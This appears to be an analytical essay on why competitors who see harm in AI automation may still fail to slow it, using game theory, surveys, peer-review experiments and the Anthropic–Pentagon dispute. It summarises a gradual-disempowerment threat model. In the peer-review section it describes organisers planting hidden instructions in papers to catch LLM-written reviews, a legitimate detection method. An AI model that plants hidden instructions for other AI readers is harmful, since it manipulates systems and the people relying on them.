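# Why competitors who agree that AI automation does harm may still fail to slow it

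## The situation and the argument about it

Competitors sometimes agree that a practice harms all of them but continue it because anyone who stops alone will fall behind. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the idea to automation: firms and governments may see that handing work and decisions to AI reduces wages, skills or human oversight, yet still automate as fast as their rivals. Whether they face this problem matters for policy, because warning people about a harm does little if they already know of it and continue only because stopping alone would put them at too great a disadvantage.

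The economist Thomas Schelling's paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with ice hockey. In 1969, shortly after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* explained why professionals still played without helmets. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them play worse and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, vowed to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he still did not.

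These men all knew about head injuries. The player who wanted a rule was not contradicting himself, because he could want to wear a helmet if everyone else did without wanting to be the only one wearing it. The only evidence that many players shared his view is his own word that most did and *Newsweek*'s remark that he spoke for many. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots, but Schelling's paper mentions no ballot. Schelling also noticed that rules can change what an act means. Wearing a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

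### Erosion, and the part that competition plays in it

Erosion here means a gradual, cumulative loss caused by AI adoption, such as a loss of wages, skills, consumer demand or human oversight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broad case that such losses could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they think the larger reason is that the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and the share of output that goes to pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and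 soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need fades, and the deliberate controls weaken too. A strike has little force when machines can replace the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

People might grow richer in absolute terms even as a shrinking share of economic and political decisions depended on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization could fail, also allows for a population that stays numerous and prosperous but permanently loses its say. It notes, however, that dependence on AI does not have to end in disempowerment.

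Competition drives much of the shift to AI. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment or supply chains, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand over control. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing it runs on, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people, with few equivalents for AI. Governments face similar pressure from other governments in defense and economic development. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist will eventually give way to those who do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Such teams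 could win on efficiency even where their output drifts from what people working alone would value.

Some of the pressure to automate does not come from competition. People may turn to AI companions because the companions are patient and always available, and a ruler may like a security force that never refuses an order. An agreement among competing firms would not remove either motive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and historical parallels. It proposes measures of human influence to track but does not show that influence has already fallen by any of them. Its main reply to the objection that people would notice the harm and coordinate is that harm in one area spreads to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion, which helps them replace more. The paper adds that some of the harm may be hard to recognize at all.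 The argument below concerns a trap that people enter knowingly, so it can cover only the erosion that competitors do see.

### The argument in four premises

Let the actors be firms that compete in a market, or states that compete for wealth and security. The argument then runs:

1. The actors recognize the harm.
2. Whoever slows alone pays a competitive penalty: it loses sales, capital, staff or security to its rivals.
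3. All of them would be better off if all slowed.
4. No available device, such as a contract, treaty, law or tax, makes joint restraint stable in time.

So the harm continues, although the actors recognize it.

The argument does not assume that competitors are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the same problem can arise whatever goals people have, provided each person pursues them separately. A company whose directors valued human oversight above profit could still automate because they believed that slowing down would only send its customers to a company that cared less about oversight.

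Each premise can be false. For example, the premise that competitors recognize the harm is false if most managers think AI is doing more good than harm, or expect new jobs to replace the lost ones.

The competitive penalty disappears if restraint pays for itself, for example because customers prefer human staff or because the automation works badly. Law can also reverse the penalty, so that companies lose ground by cutting corners. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, yet they seldom sacrifice safety to do so. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute this to regulators who reject poorly tested drugs, lawsuits that follow injuries, and patients and doctors who prefer medicines with a good record. Competition alone did not produce this result, and they find few comparable safeguards in AI development.

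The claim that all competitors would gain if all slowed is false if they profit more from general automation than they lose from the erosion. They would then have no reason to agree to stop. The claim may also be false for only some of them, since a company far ahead of its rivals may prefer to keep competing over automation. The claim also covers only the competitors. Schelling warned that organizing restraint is the problem of the people in the trap and not necessarily anyone else's, and his examples of people who might solve it include conspirators setting up a monopoly. Companies that agreed to automate less could likewise raise their own profits at the expense of customers who wanted a cheaper service.

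The fourth premise fails wherever a device works, as one did when governments restrained themselves together under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Grey and Segerie credit a clear scientific consensus, the existence of substitutes, and financial help that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. The words "in time" in the premise matter because of the Collingridge dilemma, which Grey and Segerie describe. While a technology is young and easy to redirect, nobody knows its effects well enough to act. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded that controlling it is expensive and disruptive. People may therefore recognize the harm just as the devices become harder to use. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about lobbying, the money made from automation makes the devices harder still to use.

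### Ignorance, disagreement and indifference

Harm can persist for simpler reasons, which call for different remedies. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and fire extinguishers did not know that the gases would damage the ozone layer. They needed research before they had any reason to coordinate. In other cases, people have the same evidence but disagree about whether the harm is real or large. The doubters would then see a binding pact as a sacrifice with no benefit, so better evidence has to come before any bargain.

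Indifference is easier to confuse with a trap, because the people responsible know about the harm. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer and went on selling them. According to the account Grey and Segerie cite, Ford calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. The harm fell mainly on smokers, drivers and passengers. If all the tobacco companies had sold fewer cigarettes, they would have earned less, so the premise that competitors gain from joint restraint fails. Such firms have no reason to agree to it, but liability and regulation can make them pay for the damage they do.

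Actual cases of automation are likely to mix indifference with the competitive trap. A company that dismisses its staff may care little what becomes of them and may also suffer when its rivals' dismissed workers stop buying. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)*, a formal model of automating firms, centers on that loss. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the company would sign an enforceable agreement to slow down if every rival signed too, since a trapped company would sign and an indifferent one would find a reason to refuse. Words alone are weak evidence, whether they come from a hockey player or from the heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown in 2026, because it is easy to endorse a rule that one expects never to face.

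### Two games and their remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the fourth premise more exact. In this example, two firms, A and B, each decide whether to slow their automation or automate at full speed. In each cell of the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

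**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B slows | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by automating. Automating is better for A by one unit either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever B does. B is in the same position. Both firms therefore automate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both slowing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone.

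The problem comes from an externality, an effect of an action that falls on others and that the person acting therefore doesn't take into account. When A automates, A gains one unit but B loses two, dropping from 3 to 1 or from 4 to 2. In Schelling's definition of the prisoner's dilemma, each person's best choice is the one the other would rather he did not make, and it affects the other more than it affects himself.

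Suppose the only change is that a firm wins no extra business by automating while its rival holds back, perhaps because customers turn against the only firm that automates. Its payoff then falls from 4 to 2.

**Assurance game**

| | B slows | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither firm has a dominant strategy any longer. A does best by slowing if B slows and by automating if B automates, so there are two Nash equilibria. Both firms prefer the one in which they slow, but they can still end up in the one in which they automate. Philosophers often call this game the stag hunt, after a story from Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Schelling describes people getting stuck at the inferior outcome because each waits for the others to switch.

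Trust in B can change A's best choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will slow. In both games, A's expected payoff from slowing is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, its expected payoff from automating is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. This is always one unit more, so A does better by automating even if it is certain that B will slow. In the assurance game, automating yields 2 whatever B does, so A should slow if *p* is above one half. A larger competitive penalty for slowing alone raises this threshold. If slowing alone yielded −1 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above three quarters.

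The two games need different remedies. Firms in an assurance game need grounds for confidence, such as a shared date for slowing and some way to check on each other. Once both have slowed, neither wants to go back. In a prisoner's dilemma, if B sincerely pledges to slow, A learns only that it can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own pledge, so something has to change the payoffs. A charge of two units on automating, equal to the harm done to the other firm, would make slowing dominant. A would then get 3 from slowing and 2 from automating if B slowed, and 1 and 0 if B automated. An enforceable contract with a large enough penalty would have the same effect. Firms that face the same choice repeatedly may also be able to enforce restraint by retaliating for each breach in the next round. Treating a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game means relying on promises that will collapse, while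 the opposite mistake burdens firms with enforcement they don't need.

The first three premises can hold in both games. In either table, a firm that slows alone ends up one unit worse off, and both firms do better if both slow than if neither does. So proving that firms fear falling behind doesn't establish which game they are in. That depends on what a firm would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed. The hockey players' reasons for going without helmets fit both games, though a league rule solves the problem in either case. If a helmet hampers play, a player without one keeps an advantage even when everyone else wears one, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If players are afraid of ridicule, they lose that reason to go without once everyone wears a helmet, as in the assurance game.

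With more than two actors, it also matters how many must restrain themselves together to gain from it while everybody else carries on. Schelling called the smallest such number *k*. Suppose that 12 firms compete, that slowing lowers a firm's own payoff by 1, and that each firm that slows adds 0.25 to every firm's payoff, including its own. No firm will slow alone, since it would lose 1 and gain only 0.25. Four firms that slowed together would break even, and five would each gain 0.25, so *k* is five. The seven other firms would gain 1.25 each, and any of the five would do better by leaving, so even a group whose members all gain needs a way to keep them from leaving.

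Slowing automation does not require every competitor to take part, but how far that helps depends on what the others can do. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse lose nothing when others use its light for free. Whalers who limit their catch, however many they are, gain nothing from it if enough others hunt without limit. Automation is closer to whaling wherever a firm that slows can lose customers to one that does not.

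## What it means for competitors to agree that AI is doing harm

The argument's first premise is that the competitors recognize the harm. Their agreement can mean that each privately believes AI automation does harm, that each also knows the others believe it, that this is common knowledge, or that they agree slowing down is worth what they would give up. Joint restraint can fail if any one of these is missing.

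Suppose Ana and Ben run rival accounting firms. Both have given AI the routine work that trainees used to learn from, and in ten years neither will have enough experienced accountants. Suppose also that they are in an assurance game, in which each would go back to training people if confident that the other would too.

If Ana is worried about AI but thinks Ben is happy with it, she expects him to carry on and sees no point in raising the subject. Ben may be thinking the same about her. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where people share a view but each believes the others don't. According to research cited in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), Americans underestimate popular support for climate policy by nearly half.

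Now suppose a former employee tells Ana about Ben's worries, and somebody else tells Ben about Ana's. Each knows the other is worried, but Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard about her. For all she can tell, he still expects her to automate and will automate to protect himself, so she automates too. An open conversation would make their worries common knowledge and remove this doubt. A public statement, such as the open letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, can do the same for a larger group.

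Ana and Ben may then find that they disagree about how much the harm matters. Ben may accept that he will run short of experienced accountants and still prefer the savings from AI, perhaps because he expects to recruit people from other cities. In that case, he would refuse a pact even though he recognizes the harm.

### Measuring recognition among people who keep using a product

Economists usually infer from people's purchases that a product makes them better off. That inference fails in a trap, because a person who quits alone still lives among people who use the product. The payment she demands for quitting alone therefore includes compensation for being left out. To learn whether she is glad the product exists, researchers must also ask how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to quit together.

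*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. Students first named the payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To give them a reason to answer honestly, the researchers said they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. The students then named their price for deactivating if the other participants at their university also had an offer to do so. Finally, they put a value on a shutdown for all participants on their campus, including themselves.

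| What the average user wanted for four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | To receive $55 | To receive $47 |
| Quitting when other participants also have an offer to quit | To receive $39 | To receive $37 |
| All participants on campus quitting together | To pay $24 | To pay $6 |

The same users who wanted about $50 to quit on their own would, on average, have paid for everyone to quit. The joint shutdown appealed to 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. The Instagram average was against the app only because its opponents felt more strongly than its supporters. Users who wished the apps gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. By comparison, only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies probably does not explain the results.

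The shutdown was partly hypothetical. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) explains that it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university joined. Participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram, though those who thought it more likely wanted the shutdown more. The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60% put a negative value on having it on campus for the next month.

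About 70% of users still put a positive value on keeping the app even when their fellow participants had an offer to quit. Those among them who wanted the joint shutdown face something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they would be tempted to return to the app after a campus pledge to quit. But the students' friends elsewhere would have stayed on the apps, so the experiment may understate how much appeal the apps would lose if everybody left.

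In a similar study of AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Some parents could receive the subscription or money, depending on their answers. The average offer rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%.

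In the main experiment, 993 American parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read that high school students who had learned with the AI model GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about how AI affects skills, yet they offered almost the same amount for their own child's subscription as the other parents did. But when the researchers asked whether they would prefer it "if no student was allowed to use AI tools", 57% said yes, compared with 44% of the parents who had read only about the benefits.

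The question about a ban involved no money, so the answers are weaker evidence of a wish for joint restraint than the students' choices about social media. The question also offered only a complete ban. Of the 458 parents who wanted no student to use AI but let their own child use it, a fifth said they did not want the child to fall behind. This was the most common reason, but others said their child used AI only outside schoolwork, or that they did not control what the child did.

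Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in a follow-up with 200 parents, a majority said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. A parent with that preference is in an assurance game instead. Managers could answer the same two questions about automation: how much they would need to be paid to stop alone, and how much they would pay for every rival to stop with them.

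### AI in hiring

Employers and job seekers both complain about AI in hiring and keep using it. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, reported by Fortune (2025), three in four US job seekers used AI to polish their applications, and nearly half were sending more applications than before. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls this an "AI doom loop", in which applicants use AI to apply for more jobs and employers use it to filter applicants out. Recruiting News Network's *An AI trust crisis* quotes him as saying that "the collective result is worse for everyone".

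People are using AI in hiring despite distrusting it. Only 8% of job seekers in Greenhouse's research thought AI screening made hiring fairer. Yet in LinkedIn's survey of 19,113 consumers and 6,554 human resources professionals, both groups planned to use more AI (Fortune, 2026). A survey by HireVue, another seller of hiring software, found that 77% of human resources teams used AI regularly but only about 41% fully trusted it, as reported in Allwork.Space's *AI now sits on both sides of hiring, global survey finds* (2026).

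None of this shows that hiring managers and applicants both want everyone to stop using AI. In Greenhouse's survey, 70% of hiring managers trusted AI to help them make faster and better decisions. Applicants may object to being screened by AI but still like having it write for them.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates who gains and who loses when AI writes applications. It studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for work by sending a price and a short written proposal. Before the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, workers had to put effort into tailoring a proposal to the job. Abler workers found this easier, so employers could treat a tailored proposal as a sign of ability. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid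 by $26. Once LLMs could do the tailoring, it stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the same market with proposals that carried no information. In this model, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group lost about 4% of what they gain from the market, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained slightly because the lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

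If the model is right, the strongest applicants would want everyone to write their own proposals, the weakest would not, and employers would have little reason to care. Chait's "worse for everyone" would be wrong about this market, and a pact would help some applicants and hurt others. However, the model covers only the loss of information, not other effects of LLMs, such as the work of sorting through more applications.

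Employers can also look for information elsewhere. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI cover-letter tool on a large online labor platform. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories. Relying on work histories reduces the harm to employers but probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

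### AI in scientific reviewing

Scientists who review one another's papers came closer to having a real choice about joint restraint. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference's organizers assigned each reviewer of the main research papers to one of two rules. The strict rule banned LLMs. The looser rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

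Authors could insist on the strict rule for their own paper, but any who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to work under it themselves. Authors insisted on it for 29% of the papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the strict rule, 34% preferred the looser one and half would accept either. Some authors may have wanted a ban but doubted that it would work. Even so, the figures do not suggest a shared wish to give up AI.

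In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and more senior organizers, Kim and colleagues found that at least 93% of each group they compared thought reviewers should be allowed to use LLMs for something. Far fewer supported letting an LLM identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or assess its originality. Most respondents therefore seem to want all reviewers to limit how much judgment they hand over to LLMs, rather than to stop using them altogether.

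Even a limit that most people accept is hard to keep. Among surveyed reviewers, 22.5% of those under the strict rule admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted a use that it forbade. The true rates may be higher, since the survey relied on self-reports and excluded reviewers whom the organizers had already caught. Many who admitted inappropriate use blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. In papers reviewed under the strict rule, the organizers had hidden instructions that would make an LLM insert telltale phrases into a review. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those reviewers' papers. Some respondents nevertheless thought that unenforceable limits mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

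It is uncertain whether using LLMs to review papers does harm. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the looser rule to the strict one, and acceptance rates barely differed (27.0% under the strict rule and 26.5% under the looser one). Among reviewers who used LLMs, 76% believed their reviews had improved. Neither result establishes that the reviews were accurate, and many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment does not compare reviewing with AI to reviewing without it. The experiment also did not test what rules authors want for writing papers. One respondent feared a future in which LLMs write papers designed to pass LLM reviews, but authors might want to limit this for their competitors and not for themselves.

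### What polls of the public and of firms measure

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

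Other polls found similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points, compared with 22 in the AP-NORC poll.

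Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. It also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it grew more negative.

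Published polls can correct pluralistic ignorance by showing worried people how many others are worried. But people who call the pace "too fast" have not committed to accepting the drawbacks of a slower one. In a Fox News poll that came closer to stating the tradeoff, eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important and another 34% said somewhat important. Some people who want a slower pace may change their minds if it means the United States would not lead.

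These polls also asked the public, but managers decide how much their firms automate. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that most people in every generation preferred slower AI, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers, while chief executives and investors talked of a do-or-die race. Executives may not believe what they say in public, so a comparable poll would have to ask them privately about the pace of AI and about a slowdown that also bound their rivals.

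The closest evidence from firms is about jobs. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which draws on four surveys, over nine in ten firms judged that AI had made no difference to their employment in the past three years (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). These firms may still fear a future effect on jobs, or worry about skills or oversight, but the finding gives little support to the idea that most employers think AI is already destroying jobs at their firms.

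### Doubts about the harm and doubts about the alarm

Some investors and economists deny that AI will reduce the total number of jobs. Lichtenberg describes an essay by David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who accuses pessimists of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work. George argues that when technology makes something cheaper, people want more of it and of other things, which creates new work. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of US employment in the early 20th century, but the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. By his count, about a million bookkeepers lost their jobs to spreadsheets, while the number of financial analysts grew by 1.5 million. If AI follows this pattern, rivals that automate quickly force one another to adapt, as in any competitive industry, and there is no net loss of jobs for them to prevent together.

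Recent data partly support him. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found no meaningful change in total employment from AI so far, and the Yale Budget Lab described the labor market as largely stable in April 2026. But Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. George replies that the same researchers also found growth in entry-level roles where AI assists workers.

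This evidence better supports the claim that mass job losses had not happened by early 2026 than the claim that they won't happen. The economist Anton Korinek thinks that AI able to do what people can do would break the historical pattern, because "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Total employment is also a poor measure of whether young accountants are learning their trade or whether people still check machines' decisions. George's case is therefore strongest against the claim that competitors already agree AI is destroying jobs, and much weaker against worries about skills and human oversight.

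Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI and would lose from a public backlash. Lichtenberg points out that this does not make the firm's argument wrong, and the same caution applies to AI companies that say they are alarmed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's worry is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit the company, for example by requiring rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

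Karpf's remark that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Sincerely worried people also keep competing when they are trapped, so a leader's failure to slow down does not by itself show whether the leader is trapped or indifferent. Support for regulation does not settle the question either, since a company may have both commercial and sincere reasons to ask for rules.

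Private records would be more informative. A company's internal forecasts and budgets would be evidence of whether it takes the danger as seriously as it says in public. A leading company gains from a rule that keeps all competitors in their current positions, so its support would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it continued after a rival took the lead, or if the rule hurt the company more than its rivals. Lobbying on the exact text of a bill can also reveal whether a company wants a limit that binds it or only the credit for proposing one.

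Oversight is a similar test. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators regular access to Anthropic, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that evaluators who depend on the company for pay or future jobs will not stay independent. A company would better show its sincerity by supporting a law that put evaluators inside every frontier lab, including its own, and barred the labs from choosing, paying or dismissing them.

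## What an actor loses by slowing down alone

The argument's second premise is that anyone who slows down alone suffers a competitive penalty, which is only part of the total loss from slowing down. Suppose an insurer keeps people to handle claims although AI could do the work for less. It pays their wages whatever its rivals do. If the rivals also keep their staff, they can all charge enough to cover the wages, and the insurer loses few customers. If the rivals automate and cut their prices, its customers leave. The competitive penalty is only the business the insurer loses to rivals, and a joint slowdown would remove that loss.

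### Penalty, futility and selection

Investors can penalize a company before any customer leaves, by selling its shares if they expect it to fall behind. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value its shares less. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered so much more than it was worth that, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis, even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Public benefit status is meant to relieve this pressure and gives directors more room to refuse, but experts told Ortutay that Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding whether it is benefiting society.

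A company that slows may also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable systems, though other researchers may prefer a cautious employer. It can also lose government contracts to a less restrained supplier. A government that slows also risks falling behind militarily, which is why Americans who argue against slowing so often cite China.

Restraint can also fail when the actor gives up little. Suppose a consulting firm turns down a small project that would automate 100 jobs. If there is a 90% chance that another firm will take the project, the refusal saves ten jobs on average. This futility comes from leakage, the shift of an activity from actors who hold back to actors who don't. Reimbursing the firm for its lost fee would remove the penalty for refusing but wouldn't save any more jobs. Large sacrifices can be futile too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's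 delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Someone may still make a futile refusal because they don't want to take part in the work, but they can't justify the refusal by its results.

Selection can shift a market toward automating firms even if no manager gives in to pressure. If restrained and automating firms start with equal market shares, and the restrained firms grow by 2% a year while the others grow by 10%, the restrained firms' share falls to 32% after ten years and 18% after twenty. Persuading more managers to care about the harm would slow this shift only if their firms could then keep up, or if enough of the fast-growing firms also restrained their automation.

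### How large the penalty is

The best evidence that automating firms take business from others comes from industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, but they expanded at their competitors' expense, and adoption was associated with lower overall employment. This is consistent with both a competitive penalty for firms that don't automate and selection in favor of firms that do. However, the adopters were unusually large, and some might have outgrown their rivals without robots.

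In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services, and the first question was not only about AI, but the answers suggest that many firms adopt technology before they know what they would lose without it.

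A firm can overestimate what it would lose by slowing down alone if it looks at the wrong measure, as programming shows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match either. A manager who watched only the coding activity of rivals' programmers would think them nearly three times as productive.

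A 30% increase in releases could still hurt a company that doesn't use AI. If total downloads barely grow, the extra releases may be competing for the same users, so the industry gains little while the company without AI loses market share. The penalty depends on how much a firm's sales fall relative to its rivals', which a study of total output can't measure. The penalty may also grow as AI improves and firms get better at reviewing and testing its output.

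Companies that build AI seem to lose more by falling behind. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth to a period in which customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI released an impressive one. Some observers attributed it to the season instead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus that Anthropic published for investors in October as showing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The training delay it announced a month later was a partial exception.

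If the penalty for slowing down alone is smaller than firms believe, measuring it better might do more than a treaty to slow automation, because some firms could slow alone once they knew how little they would lose. But a mistaken fear can create a real penalty. Investors who believe that a company without AI will fail may refuse to finance it, and it then loses ground even if its customers are happy.

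### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI without limits. The company had imposed those limits for years without apparent penalty. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With both bans in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

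That fall the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, said that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI would make possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. If they did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

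Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defense.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting it.

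Anthropic soon began to lose business. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In early March, however, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He was describing the designation's effects within what he believed were its legal limits, whereas the court estimate assumed that Anthropic would lose all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. Anthropic also had reason to reassure its customers and to stress the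 damage in court.

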